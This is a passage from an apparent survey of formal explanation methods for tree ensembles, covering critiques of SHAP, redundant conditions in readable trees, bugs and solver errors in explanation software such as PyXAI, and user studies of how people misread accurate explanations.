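Marques-Silva's 2023 paper gives an example with four yes/no features, a, b, c and d. The model outputs 1 only if d is "yes" and exactly two of a, b and c are "yes". When all four are "yes", the output is 0. The only abductive explanation for this output is that a, b and c are all "yes", since that makes three instead of two. Feature d is irrelevant, yet it gets the largest score, 0.17, while a, b and c get −0.12 each.

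The score for d is the average increase in the output from learning that d is "yes", taken over the cases where zero, one, two or three of the other features are already known to be "yes". With none known, the average output rises from 3/16, because three of the sixteen possible inputs give 1, to 3/8. With one or two known, it rises from 1/4 to 1/2. With all three known, it does not change. The average of these four increases is 11/64, or about 0.17.

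Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found similar cases in models with more than two classes. In one, the first of three features determines the class by itself. Its exact score is −0.04, while the two irrelevant features get −0.17 and −0.29. The calculation averages the class numbers, so renumbering the classes would change the scores. The problem also occurs with real data. In an example from *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), LIME and SHAP both gave weight to a person's family relationship, which was irrelevant to the prediction, and did not identify education as the most important feature.

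Defenders of SHAP can reply that its scores have a different purpose, which is to divide the difference between this prediction and the average one among the features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, also require that a feature's score not fall when its effect on the model grows. Neither requirement implies that a feature outside every abductive explanation must score zero. In the four-feature example, d did make an output of 1 more likely, but the other features prevented that output.

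Applicant B's refusal shows why this information can be useful. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, B's exact SHAP scores are as follows.

| Feature | SHAP score | In B's abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | −0.32 | yes |
| Not a homeowner | −0.23 | yes |
| Low debt | +0.18 | no |
| Long employment | +0.06 | no |

The two features that guarantee refusal have negative SHAP scores, and the features that counted in B's favour have positive ones. Low debt is formally irrelevant to the refusal, but B still needs it to get the loan. The SHAP scores give some indication of this, while the abductive explanation gives none. The scores become misleading when someone ignores their signs and treats the features with the largest scores as the reasons for the refusal.

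Huang and Marques-Silva answer that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal change that alters the prediction. That is true, but it follows from the hitting-set relation, so it gives skeptics no new reason to accept relevance in this sense as the right measure of importance.

The three-feature tree had a numerical output, so defenders can only partly answer these examples by pointing out that they explain a class, whereas Tree SHAP usually explains a boosted model's score. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe the same fault in models whose output varies continuously, and argue that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors "a myth".

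*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses a solver and SHAP scores together to examine XGBoost models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Stronger shaking should never lower the prediction, but the solver found a case in which it did. A plot of SHAP scores across many cases helped the engineers locate the fault, because it showed a sharp drop at the same levels of shaking, between 0.42 and 0.52 times the acceleration of gravity. The usual SHAP chart for a single prediction only divides that prediction among the features and does not show whether it makes physical sense.

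Létoffé and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but changes what it averages. Their version gives a set of known features a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Irrelevant features then always score zero. In the four-feature example, a, b and c get 1/3 each. Applicant B's income and lack of a home get 1/2 each. For applicant A, debt gets 7/12, income 3/12, and employment and home 1/12 each. The scores for each prediction add up to 1, so they can serve as shares of responsibility, unlike the three scores that Biradar and colleagues proposed. However, they no longer show that B's low debt counted in B's favour.

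The repaired scores are also hard to compute. For complex models, the program nuSHAP treats a set of features as sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it, so its scores are not based on a proof about the whole model.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The overlap averaged 0.84 and 0.70 on two datasets with single decision trees, but only 0.05 to 0.17 on three datasets with boosted trees. Ignoring the signs of the SHAP scores raised the boosted-tree range to between 0.08 and 0.43. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings, which does not fit the single-tree results. The datasets may explain part of the contrast between single and boosted trees, since two rankings of iris's four features are bound to overlap more than two rankings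 of a long list.

### Redundant conditions in readable trees

Some researchers would rather avoid complicated models than explain them. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that an explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would make the model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that readable models are often as accurate as complicated ones on tabular data with meaningful features.

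The first argument works against methods that approximate a model, such as LIME, but not against abductive explanations. An abductive explanation such as "high debt forces refusal" can be exactly true without describing how the forest treats everyone else. Rudin still has a good reason to prefer readable models, because someone who reads a small tree sees all its rules, including bad ones that didn't affect their own case.

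Advocates of formal methods reply that even readable models need explaining. Marques-Silva's 2023 paper examines a tree with five yes/no features and eight paths, built by an algorithm that aims for both accuracy and small size. Six of the paths include conditions that aren't needed to guarantee the prediction. One path tests all five features, although two are enough. In the worst case, a path can test every feature when one would be enough. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported in 2020 that, in trees built by leading learning programs, often more than 80% of the paths contained redundant conditions.

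A redundant path is a much smaller fault than an insufficient explanation, because the conditions on the path still guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva accepts this but argues that people can take in only a few conditions at a time, and that if redundancy were acceptable, a list of every feature would be an acceptable explanation too. The second argument goes too far, since a reader may cope with five conditions but not fifty. A stronger objection is that an unneeded condition can suggest a false reason. A refused applicant who rents may see an unneeded test for home ownership on the path and wrongly suspect that renting was the problem.

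Decision lists have a more serious problem, because they apply rules in order and the rule that decides a case may not guarantee the outcome by itself. Suppose a bank's list first approves anyone with a good income and a home, then refuses anyone else with high debt, and approves the rest. Applicant A is refused under the second rule, which mentions only high debt. But the bank approves homeowners with high debt and a good income, so high debt alone doesn't guarantee refusal. A full reason must also include A's low income or lack of a home to show why the first rule didn't apply.

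Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's 2023 paper *No silver bullet* centers on this problem. According to Siala and colleagues, it argues that people would have to solve NP-hard problems by hand to explain such models. Siala and colleagues add that reading the rules is enough to explain a prediction if no two rules with different predictions can apply to the same input, because the rule that applies is then itself a sufficient reason. They found that well-known rule-learning programs often produce rule sets that break this condition or contain redundancies.

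*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Rudin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related weakness, which is that trees with identical predictions can give different reasons for them. Tree 1 in the loan forest, for example, approves anyone with a good income and low debt, and it could test either one first. Applicant A fails both tests, so the path gives "low income" as the reason if the tree tests income first and "high debt" if it tests debt first, although both versions make the same decision for every applicant. McTavish and colleagues replace the tree with a logical formula that is the same for all its equivalent versions. Abductive explanations are also the same for all versions, because they depend only on the model's predictions. Both versions of tree 1 give A the same two explanations, "low income" and "high debt". A bank that follows Rudin's advice and publishes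 a single tree can still provide these explanations, since they are quick to compute for one tree.

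## Software tests: speed, length and errors of the programs that compute formal explanations

The benchmarks used solvers to judge heuristic explanations and assumed the solvers' answers were correct. But formal explanations also come from software, which translates the model, calls a solver and assembles the result. That software must be fast enough to use. It must also be free of errors and describe the model that made the decision, which was the second of the six conditions.

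### Speed and length

Izza and colleagues tested their explanation programs on 31 public datasets, using a laptop with a dual-core processor. The random forests had 100 trees if they used majority voting and 50 trees per class if they averaged the trees' probabilities. The boosted models also had 50 trees per class. The maximum tree depth ranged from three to six levels, and most explanations had a time limit of five minutes.

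With majority voting, computing an abductive explanation took less than a second on average for 29 of the datasets. The table shows the averages for five medical datasets and for the slowest dataset, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Abductive: features | Abductive: seconds | Contrastive: features | Contrastive: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid (thyroid disease) | 21 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.18 |
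| heart-c (heart disease) | 13 | 6.0 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| wdbc (breast cancer diagnosis) | 30 | 12.0 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| spectf (heart scans) | 44 | 19.8 | 0.07 | 6.4 | 0.10 |
| wpbc (breast cancer recurrence) | 33 | 20.1 | 0.65 | 8.2 | 0.14 |
| karhunen (handwritten digits) | 64 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 |

A doctor could easily wait this long for an explanation but might not read all of it, because explanations of predictions about cancer recurrence list, on average, 20 of the patient's 33 measurements.

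Scikit-learn normally averages the trees' probabilities. Izza and colleagues had to modify it to get a majority vote, so most of its users don't have majority-vote forests. Averaging makes explanations slower to compute, as the next table shows for ordinary contrastive explanations and for the smallest possible ones.

| Model | Ordinary: features | Ordinary: seconds | Smallest: features | Smallest: seconds |
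|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, majority vote | 3.0 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 1.55 |
| Forest, averaged probabilities | 3.3 | 3.51 | 1.7 | 18.10 |
| Boosted trees | 1.9 | 1.30 | 1.5 | 4.30 |

The longer search can be worth the extra time for applicants, who would rather change one thing than three. It cut the average explanation from 8.1 features to 1.5 for the averaging forest trained on handwritten digits.

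Izza and colleagues compared the MaxSAT program with an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic directly instead of translating everything into true/false variables. For abductive explanations of boosted models, MaxSAT took 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at most, while SMT averaged 16.7 seconds and took almost 25 minutes on the hardest case. These figures come from 2022 runs, which must have had a longer time limit. In the tests on averaging forests, SMT ran out of time on several of the larger models, but MaxSAT always finished. SMT was sometimes faster at finding contrastive explanations for small models with two classes.

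A solver can also check a whole model for bias. Izza and colleagues searched four forests of 100 trees for pairs of people who differ only in protected features but get different predictions. Each search took less than half a second. The solver found such pairs in models of income, reoffending and job promotion, and proved that a German credit model had no such pairs for age and gender. The promotion model treated some pairs differently by race even though it was 100% accurate on the test data. However, some of these pairs may contain combinations of features that no real person has.

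### How the test models compare with models in use

Izza and colleagues recommend their method for models with up to 100 trees per class and six levels per tree, which they describe as the standard configuration of most tree-learning programs. XGBoost does default to 100 trees of up to six levels, but the boosted trees in the tests had at most three or four. A six-level tree can have 64 leaves, compared with 16 for a four-level tree. Scikit-learn's default forest also has 100 trees but no depth limit, so its trees can easily grow beyond ten levels on large datasets. Izza and colleagues report that their translation into logic becomes unmanageable at eight to ten levels, whichever solver they use.

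They respond that larger models would not have been more accurate on their datasets, but those datasets averaged about 5,100 records, and the largest had 58,000. A bank with millions of customers might gain accuracy from deeper trees. Recent research has not tested much larger models either. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains 3,755 predictions using the same boosted models as a 2022 study, which have 50 trees per class, each at most three or four levels deep.

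The depth limit also conflicts with Bassan and colleagues' advice to use fewer, deeper trees. A bank that followed this advice would need a different program.

Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, check explanations with abstract interpretation, which calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once, instead of SAT. In a case study taken from earlier work, their program computed minimal explanations 2,500 times as fast as the previous state of the art. For some predictions it could list every minimal explanation, and in several cases there were more than 500,000. Only a small share of these were also minimum-cost explanations, where cost is a chosen measure such as length. Searching directly for a minimum-cost explanation was 27 times as fast as listing every minimal one.

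### The PyXAI dispute

PyXAI is a software library from a French research group that explains and corrects tree-based models. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) presents the library as suitable for high-risk applications because its explanations are faithful. *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, November 2025) reported incorrect explanations from PyXAI on most of the datasets tested.

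The critics checked PyXAI's output against the standard definitions. For each abductive explanation, they tested whether the listed features guaranteed the prediction and, if so, whether any feature was unnecessary. They checked contrastive explanations in the corresponding way. The critics know the field well, but they are also competitors, since Izza and Ignatiev develop rival programs.

PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* admits one bug, which the developers have fixed. It affected two-class forests when the vote was tied. Suppose the loan forest had a fourth tree that approves anyone with low debt, and the bank approved applicants when the vote was tied. If the explanation program wrongly treated a tie as a refusal, it could explain applicant A's refusal by "low income and not a homeowner", because trees 1 and 3 refuse everyone with those two values and at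 most two of the four trees can approve. But applicant B also has those values and gets the loan on a tied vote, since trees 2 and 4 approve B, so the explanation is false.

The developers say such cases don't seem frequent and would probably be rarer with more trees. In a large forest, few real applicants will have a tied vote. But ties are more likely to affect explanations, because the deletion algorithm drops every feature it can, which often leaves a worst case close to a tie.

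The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies, which were numerous, to a difference in definitions. The critics' definition lists features with their exact values, such as "aged 25". PyXAI lists conditions that the trees test, such as "over 5". The developers illustrate the difference with a model that decides whether a patient may have a certain medicine. It says yes to anyone over 5 who is either no older than 30 or has not had a particular vaccine. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the two definitions give these abductive explanations:

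| Definition | Explanation | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | aged 25 | all 25-year-olds |
| PyXAI | over 5 and no older than 30 | everyone in that age range |
| PyXAI | over 5 and not vaccinated | all unvaccinated people over 5 |

All three are true of the model. The last one is redundant by the critics' definition, because it uses both age and vaccination when the patient's exact age is enough. But it is minimal by PyXAI's definition, because neither condition alone guarantees the prediction. It also covers people whom "aged 25" leaves out, such as an unvaccinated 70-year-old. Suppose a doctor knows that children must not have the medicine. Either of PyXAI's explanations would show the doctor that the model allows it for an eight-year-old, but "aged 25" would not.

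The difference is greater for contrastive explanations. By the critics' definition, the only one is "age", although turning 26 would not change the result. PyXAI gives two: being 5 or younger, or being over 30 and vaccinated. This patient cannot become 5 or younger, but could one day be over 30 and vaccinated. A refused loan applicant would find an explanation like the second more useful than the name of a feature.

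The developers also point to the domain theory, their name for constraints that connect the conditions, such as "anyone over 40 is also over 30". A program that ignores this rule may return a contrastive explanation that depends on an impossible person who is over 40 but not over 30. The developers say that two false contrastive explanations in the critics' paper disappear when PyXAI uses the domain theory.

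The patient example shows that many of the "redundant" explanations may be correct and useful. The developers point out that some of the critics had argued for more general explanations in their own work on ranges. The definition also predates the criticism. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021), which members of the PyXAI team co-wrote, defined abductive explanations over yes/no conditions and did not require them to be minimal.

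But users could easily have misunderstood what PyXAI promised. Audemard and colleagues describe irredundant explanations as containing no unnecessary "characteristics of the input instance", which sounds more like the critics' definition. They also present the theory (rules such as "over 40 implies over 30") as optional, and their sample program requests a contrastive explanation without it. But in their reply, the developers call the theory crucial for correct explanations. Its rules follow from what the model's tests mean, so a program that ignores them explains a slightly different model.

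The critics showed that PyXAI, which was advertised as faithful, had given false explanations. The developers showed that, by PyXAI's own definition, the critics had counted too many explanations as redundant. The developers' reply gives no new error rates using that definition and the theory, so it is unclear how many errors remain. Izza and colleagues repeated the criticism in March 2026 and left PyXAI out of their speed comparison.

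Unneeded features in an explanation can still mislead an auditor. Darwiche and Hirth proved that a model is biased if a minimal explanation of one of its decisions contains a protected feature. If the feature is there only because the program failed to remove it, the auditor may accuse a bank of bias when its model never uses that feature. Audemard and colleagues acknowledge that some of PyXAI's faster explanations for forests and boosted trees can contain unneeded features, so these explanations are unsuitable for testing bias this way.

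### Errors in solvers

An explanation program can give false explanations if its solver returns a wrong answer, even if the program itself has no bugs. Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, tested MaxSAT solvers by fuzzing, which means running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated problems. They gave each problem to several solvers and compared the answers. If one solver reports a solution as the best possible and another finds a better one, the first is wrong. In 100 hours of testing, they found failures in almost all of 43 solvers from recent competitions, and in three solvers that produce certificates for their answers.

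The failures included crashes, severe slowdowns and wrong answers. A crash only leaves an applicant without an explanation, but a wrong answer can produce a false one. In the iris model, for example, petal length alone determines that a flower is a setosa. If petal length can vary, versicolor can lead setosa by up to 0.35 points and virginica by up to 0.58, so the program should keep petal length in the explanation. A faulty solver might stop at the original flower, where the other two classes trail by more than 1.1 points, and report that as their best result, causing the program to drop petal length.

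Paxian and Biere designed their problems to provoke failures, so their results don't show how often solvers fail on formulas made from real forests. But explanation programs may contain solver code that such tests don't cover. Izza and colleagues added several speed-ups to a solver called RC2. One of them, reusing earlier deductions, made the program faster in 98.6% of cases, by a factor of 2.6 on average, but it also made the solver more complicated.

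### Rounding and mismatched models

Even a correct solver can prove a result about a model that differs from the one in use, and rounding is one cause. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so a sum can depend on the number format. Suppose three boosted trees give an applicant scores of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, and the bank approves anyone with a total above zero. In exact arithmetic the total is zero, so the bank refuses the loan. In double precision, Python's usual format, adding the scores in that order gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the bank approves it. In single precision, which XGBoost uses, the total is again exactly zero.

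Rounding errors this small matter only when the total is almost exactly at the cut-off. As with ties, the worst case for an abductive explanation is more likely to fall there than a typical applicant's total. A program can guard against these errors by requiring the worst case to stay on the right side of the cut-off by more than the largest possible rounding error. In the iris example, versicolor's best possible result is still 0.08 points behind setosa, far more than rounding could account for.

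Software updates can cause larger mismatches. XGBoost adds a starting value, the base score, to the trees' total. After version 1.7.3, XGBoost changed how it stores this value, and PyXAI gave wrong predictions and explanations for models from the newer versions. The *Release Notes* report that PyXAI 2.0.0 fixes this, along with an error in handling certain feature values in models from LightGBM, another boosting program.

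A wrong base score can change the decision that a program explains. In the boosted version of the loan model, B's trees add up to 0.5, which is above the cut-off of zero. If the bank's model had a base score of 30%, XGBoost would convert it to −0.85 and add it to the total, so B would score −0.35 and be refused. An explanation program that left out the base score would still produce a proof of why B was approved, but the proof would be valid only for the trees without the base score.

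### Certificates, verified programs and independent tests

Marques-Silva told a conference in 2026 that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explanation programs for bugs. One way is to check each answer separately. Some solvers produce a certificate, a record of their reasoning that another program can verify. Researchers have recently extended certificates to weighted MaxSAT problems, the kind needed to explain boosted trees and averaging forests.

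An abductive explanation needs few certificates. The karhunen explanations list about 35 features on average, and the model chooses among ten digits. A checker needs at most nine certificates to confirm that the features are sufficient, one for each rival digit. To confirm that all 35 are necessary, it needs 35 counterexamples, each showing that the prediction can change if one feature is allowed to vary, and anyone can check these by running the forest. For a contrastive explanation, a single example proves that changing the listed features can change the prediction, and certificates are needed only to prove that the list is minimal.

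Certificates can fail too. Paxian and Biere found a case in which the solver CGSS gave a wrong answer and the checker accepted its certificate. Even a sound certificate covers only the formula the solver received, so it would still be valid if the translation had left out the base score.

Another approach is to prove that the explanation program itself is correct. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (Hurault and Marques-Silva, 2023) does this with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It covers monotonic models, in which raising a feature can only move the prediction in one direction. The loan forest is monotonic because a good income, low debt, long employment or a home never counts against an applicant. To check that "high debt" forces refusal, it is enough to run the forest on the best possible applicant with high debt, who has a good income, long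 employment and a home. Only tree 3 approves, so the forest refuses. It must also refuse every other applicant with high debt, since none is better off.

This method runs the bank's own forest, so it doesn't need a solver or a translation of the model into logic, and the whole program is small enough to verify. However, most tree ensembles are not monotonic. XGBoost can force the score to move in only one direction as a chosen feature rises, and a lender that applied this option to every feature could use the verified method. For other ensembles, a verified program would still need a solver. Paxian and Biere note that solvers written in a verified programming language can be slow.

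Independent tests work for any ensemble, but they can only find errors, not rule them out. The simplest test compares the translated model's predictions with the bank's actual decisions on past applications. This could have exposed the base-score error. A bank can also generate random applicants who fit an explanation and run its model on them. This catches common exceptions but is likely to miss rare ones. If an explanation covers 524,288 combinations of feature values and is wrong for only one, 1,000 random tests have a 0.2% chance of finding it.

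Comparing results with a second explanation program is a stronger test, especially if that program works differently, as the one by Törnblom and colleagues does. The two are unlikely to share a solver bug, although both could misread the same model file. Shared test cases also help. Paxian and Biere published the problems on which solvers had failed, and the organisers of the 2024 MaxSAT competition required every entrant to run them. After that, the average failure rate fell by more than half.

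## Experiments on understanding: what readers infer from accurate explanations

A proof can show that an explanation is true of a model, but people may still draw false conclusions from the explanation. If the bank tells applicant A only that high debt was enough for refusal, A may expect a loan after paying off the debt, though the forest's prediction would still be refusal. Only experiments with people can show how often readers make such mistakes.

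No experiment appears to have tested what readers infer from abductive or contrastive explanations computed by formal methods, at least in the preprint literature, where much of the research on them is published. Human studies are rare throughout the field. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their list left out "user study". They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five had evaluated its method with users. But many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found measured little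 more than whether participants thought the method was explainable.

The available evidence therefore concerns other kinds of explanation, and anything it suggests about formal ones is an inference.

### Whether accuracy helps readers

A guarantee of accuracy matters more if inaccurate explanations leave people worse off. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people, who looked at line charts that a simulated AI had classified by whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered, and its overlap with the true stretch was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 new ones.

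| Overlap with the true stretch | Average correct (guessing: 50%) | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the heatmap's accuracy from 100% to 70% overlap lowered participants' performance by 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22), leaving them barely better than chance. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Participants also had little sense of when the heatmap was misleading them. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully accurate ones. This supports the argument that an applicant who has only a letter can't tell a sound explanation from an unsound one.

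Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule.

The inaccurate heatmaps in this experiment were wrong in every chart. An Anchors rule that fails the formal test may be wrong for only a few of the inputs it covers, so the results are stronger evidence against accepting large errors than against accepting rare exceptions.

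### Misreading explanations that are true

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied what people infer from accurate explanations. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. The model was a decision tree for 99 participants and a logistic regression for the other 101. Both models are simple enough for researchers to verify every explanation, so participants' errors could not come from inaccurate explanations.

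Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient. For every explanation, they judged one statement that it gave enough information to decide and one that it did not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, a chart of how one patient's prediction changes with glucose and body mass index shows what happens if glucose rises to 135, but not whether those two measurements matter most for the patient, because it leaves out the other five measurements.

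| Explanation | What it showed | Correct on what it stated |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one patient's prediction changes as two features vary | 85% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter one patient's prediction | 53% |
| Whole model | The tree diagram, or the equation with its weights | 50% |

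People did much worse on statements that the explanations did not settle. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". The study's regression results imply only about 20% to 27% for the other three types. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so most participants mistakenly believed they could draw a conclusion from the explanation, rather than merely being unsure.

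Participants who better understood what an explanation stated were no better at recognising what it left out, and the two types of explanation that people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. For feature importance and the whole model, participants who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. For the other two types, the difference in confidence was not significant.

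Participants were about as good at understanding what the explanations stated with the decision tree as with the logistic regression, but their odds of recognising a gap were about 1.4 times as high with the regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people over-interpret more when a model looks easy to understand. They also report that participants tended to take the feature at the top of the tree for the most important one. That can be a serious mistake, since the first tree in the loan forest could test either income or debt first without changing any decisions. Publishing a readable tree, as Rudin recommends, therefore doesn't ensure that people will read it correctly.

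Of the four types, the counterfactual is closest to a contrastive explanation, and barely half of the participants understood what it stated. Participants in a loan experiment with 288 people also considered counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations (Cau and Spano, 2025, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*). A contrastive explanation gives less detail than a counterfactual because it names the features without their new values. This might make it easier to read, or it might leave readers with more gaps to fill.

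The exact percentages depend on the questions, because each explanation came with only one statement of each kind. The statements also differed between explanation types, so some may have been harder. The general pattern is more reliable, because readers did better on stated information than on missing information for all four types.

### How readers fill the gaps

A follow-up from September 2026 looked at how these mistakes arise and how to correct them. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, began by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had scored a fictional applicant, Alex, at 31 for an increase in a credit card limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of that score:

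- SHAP scores for Alex's six features
- a counterfactual with the smallest changes that would produce a better score
- a curve for each feature, showing how Alex's score would change if only that feature varied

Participants answered four questions about each explanation, though no single explanation answers all four. The questions were which three features had the biggest impact, whether a certain feature counted for or against Alex, whether raising that feature would improve the score, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50.

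The interviewees generally read the stated information correctly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine ranked the features by the steepness or shape of the curves and expected Alex's curves to hold for other applicants. Four treated the SHAP scores as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. One of them reasoned that three features had counted against Alex, so their values must be low and Alex should raise them. But a negative score doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature. For example, someone with too many loans would need fewer.

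Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on technical details that they hide.

Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably help people, even though together the explanations answered every question. People tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered questions by producing a suitable explanation did not reliably correct them either. One interviewee read the SHAP scores and still insisted that the important features were the ones in the counterfactual. Proposals to give applicants a complete list of reasons could run into the same problem. A's three abductive and two contrastive explanations contain everything A needs to know about the refusal, but A might settle on one and misread the rest.

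The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when and why an explanation can't answer their question, then supplies one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or curves. One group received only the explanation, another used a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's limits without supplying the missing information, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the explanation did not contain the answer, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

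| Average correct | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Stating the limits raised recognition of gaps by 21 points for SHAP and 18 for the curves. The full version raised it by 37 and 44 points, respectively. These effects are large, but people still missed more than a third of the gaps.

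The chatbot repeatedly told people that an explanation couldn't answer their question, so they may simply have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. That alone should have made them do worse on the answerable questions, but with SHAP they did better, and for the curves the full chatbot also improved answers to these questions by 13 points. The online experiment had no group that received additional explanations without a statement of the limits, so the evidence that more information alone is not enough comes from nine interviews.

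### Rules, ranges and "even if" explanations

SHAP scores and curves look little like abductive explanations. The rules produced by Anchors are much closer, and Darwiche and Hirth note that Anchors can be viewed as approximating sufficient reasons. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems (2024)* argues for such rules on the grounds that their if-then form encourages valid reasoning. Someone who knows the rule and sees that its conditions hold can infer the prediction.

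Tests of whether rule-based explanations such as Anchors help people predict a model's output have given mixed results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found LIME more helpful than Anchors for tabular data. It collected over 2,100 responses, but from only 32 students, spread over ten combinations of dataset and method. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people using Anchors made more precise predictions with less effort.

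Their own experiment, with 340 participants, suggests that the answer depends on the data. People predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features, using a list of weights, a small decision tree that approximated the network, or both. Weights helped more with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People found the tree, but not the weights, harder to use from memory than when they could see it. This difference may matter more for a loan officer, who handles dozens of cases a day and may rely on memory, than for an applicant, who can reread a letter.

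Participants were also worse at finding a change that would alter the network's decision than at predicting the decision. Refused applicants need to find such a change. An explanation such as "high debt" lets A predict how the bank will treat other people with high debt, but A mostly wants to know what to change.

The wording of even a short rule can mislead readers. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) describes a slide shown to participants with an Anchors rule about mushrooms. According to the slide, the AI would predict "edible" with 97.2% certainty for any mushroom that met the listed conditions. That figure describes the model's predictions, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that the mushroom is safe to eat.

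*Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) compared three ways of presenting a medical risk estimate: the model's raw rules, a radar chart and a list of factors with relevance scores. Participants found the simplified versions easier to interpret, but the list doesn't show which conditions belong together in a rule. For example, one list gave the number of affected lymph nodes a relevance of 100% and the number removed 65%. If the earlier results carry over, readers may also over-interpret such a list more because it looks so simple.

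Length is a particular concern for abductive explanations, which averaged 20 measurements for the forest that predicted breast cancer recurrence. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) varied the length of sets of rules about recipes and medical cases. Longer sets took people more time and satisfied them less, but had much less effect on accuracy. People also slowed down when the rules used a named concept in place of a combination of conditions. Researchers had expected such names to save time, as *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) explains. A bank that wrote "financially stable" instead of "good income and long employment" would therefore shorten its letters but might not make them quicker to read.

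Explanations with ranges, like those described earlier, have also been tested in an experiment. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI. Some saw counterfactuals with a single new value for each feature, some saw counterfactuals with a range, and others saw no explanation. With the AI's own estimate on the screen, people who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw single values did not. Röber and colleagues interpret this as better understanding of the model, but the ranges may only have persuaded people to stay closer to the AI's estimate. When participants later had to predict what the AI would estimate for new houses, no type of explanation made a significant difference.

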